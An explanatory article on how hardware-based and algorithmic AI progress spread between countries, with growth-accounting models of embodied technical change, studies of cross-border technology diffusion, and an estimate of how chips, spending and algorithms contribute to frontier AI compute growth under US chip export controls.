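# How hardware-based and algorithmic AI progress spread between countries

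## What are the two kinds of AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve through two broad kinds of progress, in hardware and in algorithms. As engineers make computer chips faster and cheaper, and companies buy more of them, developers can train larger systems and run them for more people. Researchers also find better algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns from data and produces answers, which let developers get more out of the chips they already own. Better hardware has to be manufactured, shipped and supplied with power, while knowledge of better algorithms can spread through published papers or people who know the methods. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The effect of such a restriction on a country depends on how much the country can still gain from better algorithms without the chips.

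### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A total in FLOP measures how much arithmetic a job takes, while a rate in FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (a quadrillion operations every second) for a full day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, a conversion used in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that models competition between states over AI.

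Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the most of any known training run, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The researcher Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A single H100 running constantly at that speed would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4. Developers therefore spread the first stage of training, which takes the most computation, over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

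Training builds a model. Software feeds the model a vast number of examples, compares its guesses with the right answers, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each mistake. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot plans a trip for somebody. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, and a single running copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. But a developer trains each model once and runs inference for every answer, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to inference.

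A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of AI models, explains that each weight sets the strength of a connection in the network, and that together they capture what the model has learned. The weights are stored in a file. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would take up about two terabytes, which still fits on a pocket-sized drive.

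### Cheaper chips and thriftier algorithms

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. In 2019, a developer could rent a TPU v3, an AI processor from Google, for $8 an hour and get a peak speed of about 420 trillion FLOP per second. By 2024, an H100 rented for about $3.44 an hour and reached about 1,979 trillion. A dollar therefore bought roughly 190 quadrillion operations in 2019 and 2,100 quadrillion in 2024, which Gundlach rounds to an elevenfold improvement. Real programs never reach peak speed, and a rental price includes the owner's margin, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A developer with access to the newer machine gets this benefit without needing a new idea.

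Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun isolates it almost perfectly because every contestant uses eight H100 chips. They race to train a small language model until it predicts unseen text to a fixed standard. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's history and found that 36 contributors cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Gundlach estimated the number of operations behind the records and found that nearly all the saving came from doing fewer of them. Fuller use of the chips and similar software gains contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

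"Algorithmic progress" usually covers more than algorithms in the strict sense. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques, since these also let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation.

The two kinds of progress combine in a simple way. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write it as a chain of two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*), where *f<sub>h</sub>* stands for hardware price-performance. The algorithm then turns that budget into a model with performance *p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*b*), where *f<sub>a</sub>* stands for algorithmic efficiency. Put together,

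*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)).

An improvement in either function raises the performance that a fixed sum buys, or lowers the sum that a fixed performance costs.

GPT-2 shows both kinds of progress. OpenAI trained the full-sized version in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model that scored higher on the same set of tests for about $73, using eight H100s for about three hours (reproduced in Willison 2026). If cheaper hardware explains about elevenfold of this 600-fold fall in cost, as the rental figures suggest, a factor of around fifty remains for better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips. Some of that remainder comes from avoiding waste. OpenAI ran the same text through GPT-2 many times, and Gundlach points out that later developers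 generally make a single pass through better text. This split applies to one small model, and the split for frontier models is harder to work out.

Some gains need both a new chip and a new method. Newer chips can work with less precise numbers, which take less time to multiply, and Pilz and colleagues credit such specialised features with raising price-performance by up to a factor of ten. A developer gets that gain only with a training method that tolerates the rounding, and a method written for those number formats helps little on older chips that lack them.

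### Why chips and algorithms cross borders differently

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, which is true of a bus seat but not of a bus timetable. Excludability is a separate property, and it means that an owner can keep other people from using the good. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines a good as non-excludable if stopping people from using it is too costly or impractical.

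A chip is a rival good, because while one company trains a model on it, nobody else can use that capacity. It is also excludable, because whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Few firms can supply advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market in designing the main type of data-center AI chip. Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can count. Officials can define them by measured performance, as the US rules do, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that regulators have already had to revise the definition.

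Large numbers of chips are hard to hide even after delivery. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Outsiders can estimate who has how many chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) even estimates how much capacity five leading developers use. Customs figures don't capture the use of chips in other countries, though. Most AI developers rent time on chips in someone else's data center, so they can use chips abroad without importing them.

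An algorithm is non-rival, meaning that a thousand laboratories can use the same training method at once without slowing each other down. After publication, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. METR sorted the winning ideas in the speedrun by origin. Those that contestants took directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster, those they adapted from earlier work 3.0 times, and those they invented 1.6 times. These factors multiply to the total speedup of about 31. One researcher did the sorting with help from an AI model, so the exact split is uncertain, but borrowed ideas clearly accounted for most of the speedup. Ideas from the speedrun also spread to other developers. Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that originated there, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large models from Chinese companies.

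Still, a non-rival method isn't necessarily available to everyone, because a company can keep it secret. Leading laboratories increasingly use proprietary algorithms for their largest systems, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance. Sastry and colleagues expected this and pointed to OpenAI, which disclosed far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Secrecy gives weaker protection than physical possession because hackers can steal a method without removing the original, and nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

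The same paper rates the main ingredients of AI on four properties that would help a government control them. Its ratings for compute, algorithms and finished models are as follows.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability (can outsiders notice it?) | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability (can an owner keep others out?) | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability (can anyone measure it?) | High | Medium | Low |
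| Supply chain concentration (do few firms provide it?) | High | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments from early 2024, not measurements. The single "low" rating for the excludability of algorithms covers cases as different as a published paper and a guarded trade secret.

Compute export controls are government limits on selling foreign buyers advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, or access to them. These controls work only to the extent that AI progress depends on chips, because a country can still run better algorithms on the hardware it already has.

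### Trained weights fit neither kind neatly

Model weights, in the last column of the table, are hard to classify. Producing the weights of a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, so they depend on hardware. But the finished weights are a file, which can be copied without repeating that computation. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, weights compactly encode the results of months of engineering, carefully chosen data and millions of dollars of computing, and a competitor who obtained them could use them at negligible extra cost. Copying the weights can therefore let one country benefit from compute that another has already used.

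Weights also spread without theft, because many developers publish them, a practice known as open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that nobody can recall weights once they are published. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), organizations in countries without AI chips can download smaller versions of these models, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs, which partly gets around the hardware barrier. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on some of the stronger model's ability even if its weights never leave the owner's servers.

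Whoever copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and larger models and more users require more chips. Copying the weights also doesn't give them the means to train a successor. Someone who copies an algorithm instead learns how to make new models but has to find all the compute.

Models are usually files, but at least one firm, Taalas, permanently burns the weights of a single model into a chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an ordinary AI chip. A buyer cannot load a different model onto the chip or easily copy the one it contains, and customs could count the chips like any other device.

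How far a country falls behind when it cannot buy enough chips therefore depends on the answers to several questions. How much of AI progress comes from hardware, and how much from algorithms? Does a better algorithm help a laboratory with few chips as much as one with many, and can the laboratory with few chips keep finding new algorithms? What has crossed borders since the United States began restricting chips, and how far are Chinese models behind American ones?

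## What is capital-embodied technical change, and how has it spread between countries?

Technical change is capital-embodied when a producer can benefit from it only by installing new equipment, and disembodied when it works with the equipment already in place. A faster chip is embodied change, while a better training method that runs on existing chips is disembodied. Economists drew this distinction in the mid-twentieth century with industrial machinery in mind, but their methods also apply to a country that can copy algorithms and cannot buy the newest chips.

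### Solow's residual and the vintage model

The American economist Robert Solow (1957), in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, proposed a way to measure technical progress, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose that an economy's output *Y* depends on its capital *K* (machines and buildings), the hours that people work *L*, and a general level of productivity *z*. Solow's method does not require an exact formula, but the simplest one to work with is the Cobb–Douglas form:

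*Y* = *zK*<sup>*a*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*a*</sup>.

The exponent *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which is roughly 0.3 in the United States. If *g* stands for a yearly growth rate, it follows that

*g<sub>Y</sub>* = *g<sub>z</sub>* + *a* *g<sub>K</sub>* + (1 − *a*) *g<sub>L</sub>*.

Statistical offices measure everything in this equation except *g<sub>z</sub>*, so economists find it by subtraction. If output and capital both grow by 3% a year and hours by 1%, capital contributes 0.9 percentage points of growth and labor 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are the Solow residual, also called total factor productivity growth. Solow found that US output per hour outside farming doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that the residual accounted for seven eighths of the rise.

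In this formula, a rise in *z* makes every machine more productive, including old ones. Solow came to doubt that. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote a 1960 paper in which he called it a striking assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress". He thought most innovations have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment and someone else buys it. For example, a railway gains nothing from a better engine while it keeps running its old locomotives.

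Solow's 1960 paper replaced the assumption with a vintage model, in which each machine carries the technology of the year when it was made. The capital stock changes over time according to

d*K*/d*t* = *qI* − *δK*.

Here *I* is investment, measured in forgone consumption, and *δ* is the rate at which machines wear out. The new term, *q*, is the amount of effective capital that one unit of investment buys. If *q* doubles in ten years, $1,000 spent on machines today adds as much to *K* as $2,000 did a decade ago. Growth in *q* is called investment-specific technical change, because a country benefits from it only if it buys machines.

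The formula for long-run growth takes two steps. Suppose that hours are constant and that the country always invests the same share of its output, so that *I* grows as fast as *Y*. Capital can then grow at a steady rate only if *qI* grows at that same rate, which means that *g<sub>K</sub>* = *g<sub>q</sub>* + *g<sub>Y</sub>*. Putting this into the growth equation gives *g<sub>Y</sub>* = *g<sub>z</sub>* + *a*(*g<sub>q</sub>* + *g<sub>Y</sub>*), and solving for *g<sub>Y</sub>* gives

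*g<sub>Y</sub>* = (*g<sub>z</sub>* + *a* *g<sub>q</sub>*) / (1 − *a*).

If hours are growing, the same expression gives the growth of output per hour. Equipment progress is weighted by capital's income share, *a*, because better machines raise output only through the capital stock. The denominator is needed because higher output funds more investment, which raises output again. With *a* at 0.3, this feedback turns each percentage point in the numerator into about 1.4 points of growth.

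### How prices reveal embodied change

Dale Jorgenson raised an objection in *The Embodiment Hypothesis* (1966). If machines improve by 3% a year but statisticians record only what firms spent on them, then with *a* at 0.3, output grows 0.9 points faster than the recorded inputs can explain. A rise in *z* of 0.9% a year would produce exactly the same figures. According to *Decomposing technical change* (1993), a reader of the literature in the late 1960s might well have concluded that nobody could separate the two kinds of technical change. Robert Hall then showed that prices of used equipment, together with the interest rate, supply some of the missing information. If a year-old machine that has hardly worn sells for much less than a new one, buyers probably think the new one is better.

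Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used the prices of new equipment instead. Fisher (1999), in *The new view of growth and business cycles*, explains that if equipment makers improve their methods while the methods for making consumption goods stay the same, equipment becomes cheaper relative to consumption goods. Under competition, *q* therefore equals the price of consumption goods divided by the price of equipment of constant quality. Adjusting for quality can make a large difference. In an example from Cummins and Violante (2002), *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, a computer costs the same as its predecessor of five years earlier but has ten times the power, so its constant-quality price has fallen by 90%.

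Greenwood and colleagues found that *q* rose by 3.21% a year in the United States between 1954 and 1990, while *z* rose by only 0.39%. They split capital into equipment (income share 0.17) and structures (0.13), and assumed that only equipment had its own technical progress. The formula gives (0.39 + 0.17 × 3.21) / (1 − 0.30), or 1.34% annual growth in consumption per hour, with 58% of that growth coming from equipment progress.

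Other researchers have estimated very different shares. *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital* (Hulten 1992) attributed only about 20% of residual growth in US manufacturing to embodied change. Hulten and Greenwood's team started from much the same price evidence, as *Quantifying Embodied Technological Change* points out, so most of the gap between their results must come from something other than that evidence.

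In *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, Oulton (2004) compared the 1997 results with figures that Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh had compiled from official US statistics. Greenwood and colleagues had argued that Jorgenson's way of accounting for growth was flawed in principle, but Oulton showed that their model is a special case of Jorgenson's method. He then applied both methods to both sets of data. The second and third rows below show the results.

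| Source of the data | Period | Embodied share, by growth accounting | Embodied share of long-run growth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulten (manufacturing only) | 1949–83 | about 20% | – |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 1954–90 | 38% | 58% |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1958–96 | 26% | 37% |
| Cummins and Violante | 1947–2000 | about 20% | 60% |
| Greenwood and Jovanovic | postwar | – | 63% |

Most of the difference between the second and third rows comes from the price data. Official price indexes implied that *q* rose by 1.23% a year, compared with 3.21% in the series that Greenwood's team used, which makes larger adjustments for quality. Oulton did not try to determine which series is more accurate.

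The rest arises because the two methods measure different things. Growth accounting measures how much progress in equipment-making adds to the economy's overall productivity, so it weights that progress by the share of output that goes into equipment, 7.3% in this case. The long-run formula uses equipment's 17% share of income and gives the growth the country would have if only equipment were improving, including the effect of the extra investment that follows. Greenwood and Krusell (2007), in *Growth accounting with investment-specific technological progress*, replied that the choice of approach matters a lot. Cummins and Violante's results support them. With one set of prices, growth accounting gave about 20% and the long-run formula 60%, although the first figure is a share of all output growth and the second a share of growth per hour. The long-run formula is the better guide to what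 a country loses without new machines, because the country would also lose the investment those machines would have paid for.

Prices are an imperfect guide to *q*. Oulton notes that equipment can get cheaper without faster technical progress. If making equipment takes more capital and less labor than making consumption goods, rising wages alone will push down its relative price. A chipmaker with market power can also raise its margin and keep some of the gain from better technology, so the buyer's *q* rises more slowly than the technology improves.

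Technical progress that a buyer gets by buying a machine is know-how for the machine's maker. Oulton shows that, in the 1997 model, the growth of *q* is the gap between productivity growth in making equipment (3.60% a year) and in making consumption goods (0.39%). A country that learned to make the machines equally well would no longer need to import the progress, which gives governments a reason to restrict chipmaking tools as well as chips.

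### A worked example with compute

The formula extends easily to an economy with compute as one type of capital and everything else as another. Compute deserves separate treatment, because the prices of different kinds of equipment have moved very differently, as Gourio and Rognlie (2020) show. If *e* is the income share of compute, *s* is that of all other capital, and only compute has embodied progress, then

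*g<sub>Y</sub>* = (*g<sub>z</sub>* + *e* *g<sub>q</sub>*) / (1 − *e* − *s*).

Suppose that compute earns 2% of national income and other capital 30%, for a total of 32%. Suppose also that hardware price-performance rises by 26 log points a year, which is a 30% increase (a log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, and log points from successive years simply add up). The contribution of better hardware to growth is then

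0.02 × 0.26 / 0.68 = 0.0076,

or about 0.8 percentage points a year. A country that could neither buy the improved machines nor make them would forgo this growth. It would lose 0.52 points directly, because its compute would stop getting better. The other 0.24 points would disappear because a poorer country invests less in everything.

A delay reduces output much less than a complete ban does. If a country always gets each generation of machines five years late, its compute improves as fast as everyone else's and its long-run growth rate is the same. But its output stays about 3.8% lower than it would be without the delay, which is five years' worth of the 0.76 points.

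These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The loss is proportional to the income share of compute, so a share of 4% would roughly double it. At the rental prices in the previous section, a dollar bought eleven times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019, which implies growth of 48 log points a year instead of 26, and a loss of 1.4 points. The example also assumes that *g<sub>z</sub>* stays the same, meaning that the country keeps receiving every improvement that does not need new hardware.

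### Neutral and factor-augmenting change

Both neutral and factor-augmenting technical change can be either embodied in new equipment or disembodied. Neutral change raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of inputs, as *z* does in Solow's formula. Factor-augmenting change has the same effect as giving the producer more of one input. For example, if output depends on *BK* instead of *K*, doubling *B* has the same effect as doubling the number of machines.

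| | Acts like more of one input | Raises output equally for any mix of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Needs new equipment | A chip that is twice as fast | A new factory design that gets more from both machines and workers |
| Works with existing equipment | A training method that needs half the arithmetic | A better way of organizing a whole company |

People often blur these distinctions when they discuss AI. A chip that is twice as fast and a training method that needs half the arithmetic can have the same effect on what a laboratory achieves, and researchers count both as increases in effective compute. But a laboratory has to buy the chip, whereas it can copy the method. Halving the arithmetic is equivalent to doubling the number of chips, so the method is worth a thousand extra chips to a laboratory that owns a thousand but only ten to one that owns ten. Whether real AI algorithms behave like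 this is an empirical question.

Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a clear historical case of disembodied change. According to detailed inventories, the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States added no equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, a total increase of more than half.

The Cobb–Douglas formula does not distinguish neutral from augmenting change, because (*BK*)<sup>*a*</sup> equals *B*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*a*</sup>. Doubling the effectiveness of every machine is equivalent to raising *z* by a factor of 2<sup>*a*</sup>. This equivalence holds because Cobb–Douglas fixes capital's income share however cheap machines become. If producers cannot easily substitute machines for workers, the share changes, and the two kinds of progress have different effects.

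*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2024) treats production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Capital can improve by getting better at tasks that machines already do or by taking over tasks from workers. Jones and Liu describe a "tug of war" between the two over how income is divided.

A company that needs machine work and human work in fixed proportions shows why. If it spends $50 on each and the machines become twice as productive, the same machine work costs $25, and its share of total spending falls from a half to a third. If machines then also take over tasks that cost $20 in wages and do them for $10, spending on machines rises to $35 and wages fall to $30, which brings the machines' share back above half. If automation raises capital's share of income as much as cheaper machine work lowers it, that share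 stays constant and the economy can grow steadily, even though all the progress comes from machines.

The framework also helps to explain why computers have had a limited effect on the wider economy. Computing has become far cheaper, but as its price falls for a fixed set of tasks, those tasks take up a smaller share of spending, and further improvement matters less. The 2% share in the worked example will therefore shrink if compute only gets better at what it already does, and a country cut off from new chips will lose less each year. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, the share and the loss will both grow.

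### How national accounts record AI

National accounts, the official statistics behind these estimates, do not separate embodied from disembodied progress in AI. They count servers and AI chips as investment in equipment and data centers as investment in structures. Cummins and Violante note that US statisticians have counted software as investment in its own right since 1999. Before that, they counted only programs that manufacturers had built into their equipment. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, adds data as an asset and lists AI separately within software.

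A company that trains a model for its own use does not sell it, so statisticians have to value the model by what it cost to produce. This means two equally capable models can be recorded at very different values if one developer used a more efficient method. Open-weight models are even harder to account for, because when a firm downloads one from abroad for free, no payment takes place and its country's accounts show no new asset. Any extra output is counted in the residual as if it were disembodied progress, even though a developer abroad used a great deal of compute to train the model. Hulten shows that unrecorded improvements in capital inflate the residual, so errors in the hardware accounts end up there too. A country's total factor productivity is therefore a poor measure of how much AI know-how it has absorbed.

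### Machines across borders

Most countries make little of their own advanced equipment, so they depend on imports for the technical progress embodied in it. Baily (1990) judged that postwar patterns of investment and productivity in rich OECD countries supported the idea that some technology is embodied in capital. It is harder to determine how much poor countries lose when machines are expensive or hard to import.

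Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum (2001), in *Trade in Capital Goods*, started from the fact that a handful of countries do most of the world's research and export most of its equipment. In their model, buyers in every country choose the cheapest source of each machine, allowing for transport and other trade barriers. They fitted the model to data on equipment production and on trade between pairs of countries, and used the pattern of trade to infer the effective price of machines in each country. They attributed about 25% of productivity differences between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that to trade barriers.

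That study inferred its prices from a model. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2007), in *Relative Prices and Relative Prosperity*, used prices collected in shops and catalogs and found that investment goods cost no more in poor countries than in rich ones. Machines look expensive in poor countries because consumption goods are cheap there. A poor country has to give up a lot of consumption for each machine because it is relatively unproductive at making machines or the goods it could trade for them. If Hsieh and Klenow are right, removing barriers at the border would help less than Eaton and Kortum's estimate suggests.

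Countries also differ widely in the mix of equipment they install. Francesco Caselli and Daniel Wilson (2004) showed this in *Importing Technology* using imports of nine types of equipment, a reasonable measure of what is installed in the many countries that make little equipment themselves. They attributed the differences to how productive each type of equipment is in itself and how well it works with other resources, such as skilled labor, that are abundant in some countries and scarce in others. They concluded that the mix of equipment could account for part of the measured differences in total factor productivity between countries. A country that is free to buy the most advanced machines may therefore have good reason not to, if it lacks the skilled workers to run them.

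### Ideas across borders

Ideas are free to copy, but they have not spread evenly either. *International R&D Spillovers* (David Coe and Elhanan Helpman, 1995) studied 21 OECD countries and Israel between 1971 and 1990. For each country, it calculated a stock of past research at home and a stock of foreign research, weighting each trading partner's research by how much the country imported from it. Productivity rose with both stocks, and foreign research had a stronger effect in countries that imported more. The paper estimated that about a quarter of the benefit from research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners.

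Coe and Helpman's result seems to show that imported goods carry knowledge. Wolfgang Keller's *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (1998) tested this by replacing each country's real trading partners with randomly chosen ones, which explained productivity about as well. Foreign research may well raise productivity at home, but this finding removes most of the evidence that the benefit arrives through trade. Keller's *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion* (2002) found that the benefit from another country's research fell by half with about every 1,200 kilometers of distance, although knowledge became more global over the period studied. Published papers can easily be shared over any distance, so the pattern suggests that much useful knowledge spreads through people who meet and work together.

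In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate how long countries took to adopt a technology after its invention. Records of a technology's first use are often missing, so they estimated its arrival date from the shape of its later adoption curve. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Most of the 15 technologies combine equipment with knowledge, so the 45 years cannot be divided into a delay for machines and a delay for ideas.

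The timing of first adoption may matter less than it used to. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they use each technology has widened. They attributed 80% of the income divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these changes in adoption, which suggests that a country can have a technology for decades without benefiting much from it.

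New technologies spread slowly even within the United States. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that a sample of 265 innovations took 41 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual spread. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while diesel locomotives, a smaller change, took 12. Firms delay replacing old machines that still work and are already paid for, some do not know that a new method exists or suits them, and experienced workers are scarce at first. Firms that adopt a new technology also have to learn to use it. A study of 2,000 American firms found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years. By one estimate, implementing new technologies costs the United States about twenty times as much as the research behind them.

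These costs can hide the benefits of a new technology for a long time. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which equipment begins to improve faster, as it did when computers arrived, while firms take time to adopt and master the new machines. Labor productivity fell below its old trend and took about thirty years to catch up. When they removed the need to learn how to use the machines, productivity caught up ten years sooner.

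Machines spread slowly because each user has to pay for one and learn to run it. Ideas are free, but they also spread slowly because each user has to find out about them and acquire the skill to apply them. A downloaded model reduces the skill users need, since much of it is already built into the file.

The historical record is less reliable for predicting what happens when a government deliberately withholds machines, because most of the countries in these studies were held back by high costs or a shortage of skills. China has skilled engineers and its own chip industry, but it faces a ban on the best equipment. Its situation is closer to the delay in the worked example, and its losses depend mainly on how many years its hardware falls behind and how much of AI progress comes from hardware.

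## How much of AI progress comes from hardware, from spending and from algorithms?

At current rates, better chips account for about a tenth of the yearly growth in the effective compute behind the largest AI models. Higher spending accounts for about half, and better algorithms for the remaining 40%. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a stated baseline. A laboratory with 100 units of physical compute and algorithms three times as efficient as the baseline has 300 units of effective compute.

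The estimates for chips and spending are fairly solid. The estimate for algorithms is much weaker, because researchers have measured algorithmic progress in several ways and their results range from about 1.1-fold to 60-fold a year.

### The accounting identity

A developer's physical compute is the money it spends on computing, *S*, multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys, *H*. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, gives effective compute:

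*E* = *S* × *H* × *A*.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the growth rates add up:

*g<sub>E</sub>* = *g<sub>S</sub>* + *g<sub>H</sub>* + *g<sub>A</sub>*.

If all but one of the growth rates are known, the last can be calculated from the others, as with Solow's residual. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020. The usual estimate of growth in hardware price-performance has been about 1.3× a year, which implies that spending grew about 3.8× a year (5 / 1.3). If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year (5 × 3).

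| Term | Growth in one year | Log points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.8× | 135 | 50% |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3× | 26 | 10% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 110 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15× | 271 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Epoch AI's newest figure for price-performance, updated in November 2026, is 1.49×. Using it raises the hardware share to 15%, lowers the spending share to 45%, and implies that spending grew by about 3.4× a year. That growth rate is close to a separate estimate on the same dashboard, in which training costs grow by 3.5×.

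Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress affects the algorithmic share more than uncertainty about the growth of training compute does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year for algorithms, which would put their share between 30% and 53%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for training compute growth, 4× to 6× a year, moves that share only between 38% and 44%.

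A country that cannot buy chips loses more than the 10% or 15% of progress attributed to hardware, because extra spending raises compute only if there are chips to buy. A complete ban therefore puts at risk the contributions of both spending and hardware, which together make up 59% of the total. A country that can still buy older chips, or make its own, loses less.

### Measuring compute, chips and spending

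*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a language model's training compute with the standard approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers often keep *N* and *D* secret, so part of the 5× trend is based on outside estimates.

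Epoch AI now measures price-performance by dividing the performance of the chips bought each quarter by their cost in constant dollars. This average is lower than the best value on the market because most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are high. It improves in bursts, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or an improvement of about 1.5× a year over nine years.

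Other researchers start from chip specifications. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or 1.62× a year. Release prices doubled about every five years, or 1.15× a year, so speed per dollar rose about 1.4× a year. They think some earlier studies found slower progress because those studies gave too much weight to chips that few people use.

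All these figures describe peak speed. Chips also have to fetch data from memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so fast chips can spend more of their time waiting for data. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings. It also uses 32-bit speed, although most AI training now uses faster, less precise number formats. Some of these omissions make progress look faster and others make it look slower, and a range of 1.3× to 1.5× a year seems reasonable.

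Spending is less likely than hardware or algorithms to keep growing at its present rate. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs is growing 5× a year. The biggest developers have therefore been taking a larger share of new chips, running them for longer, or both. If both rates continued for five years, until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much computing power as today, but chip sales would grow only about a hundredfold.

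### Holding performance fixed

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because developers usually improve their algorithms and enlarge their models at the same time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) separated the two by choosing a fixed level of performance and measuring how little compute each later method needed to reach it. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images.

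Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They retrained the networks, mostly from public code, until each first did at least as well as AlexNet. They then multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the training data and by the number of passes. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. The required compute had halved every 16 months, which is a fall of about 1.7× a year. Hardware following the original Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

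The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It trained for 90 passes through the data but had come within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have cut the saving to 30-fold. The saving also varied by task, reaching 61-fold in three years in machine translation.

Hernandez and Brown thought that their method understated progress, since it measures progress only from when some network first reaches the target. It therefore excludes the ideas that made AlexNet possible, although matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They tried to include such advances by defining effective compute by how much someone would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest experiments by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and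 got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work.

### Fitting an equation to many models

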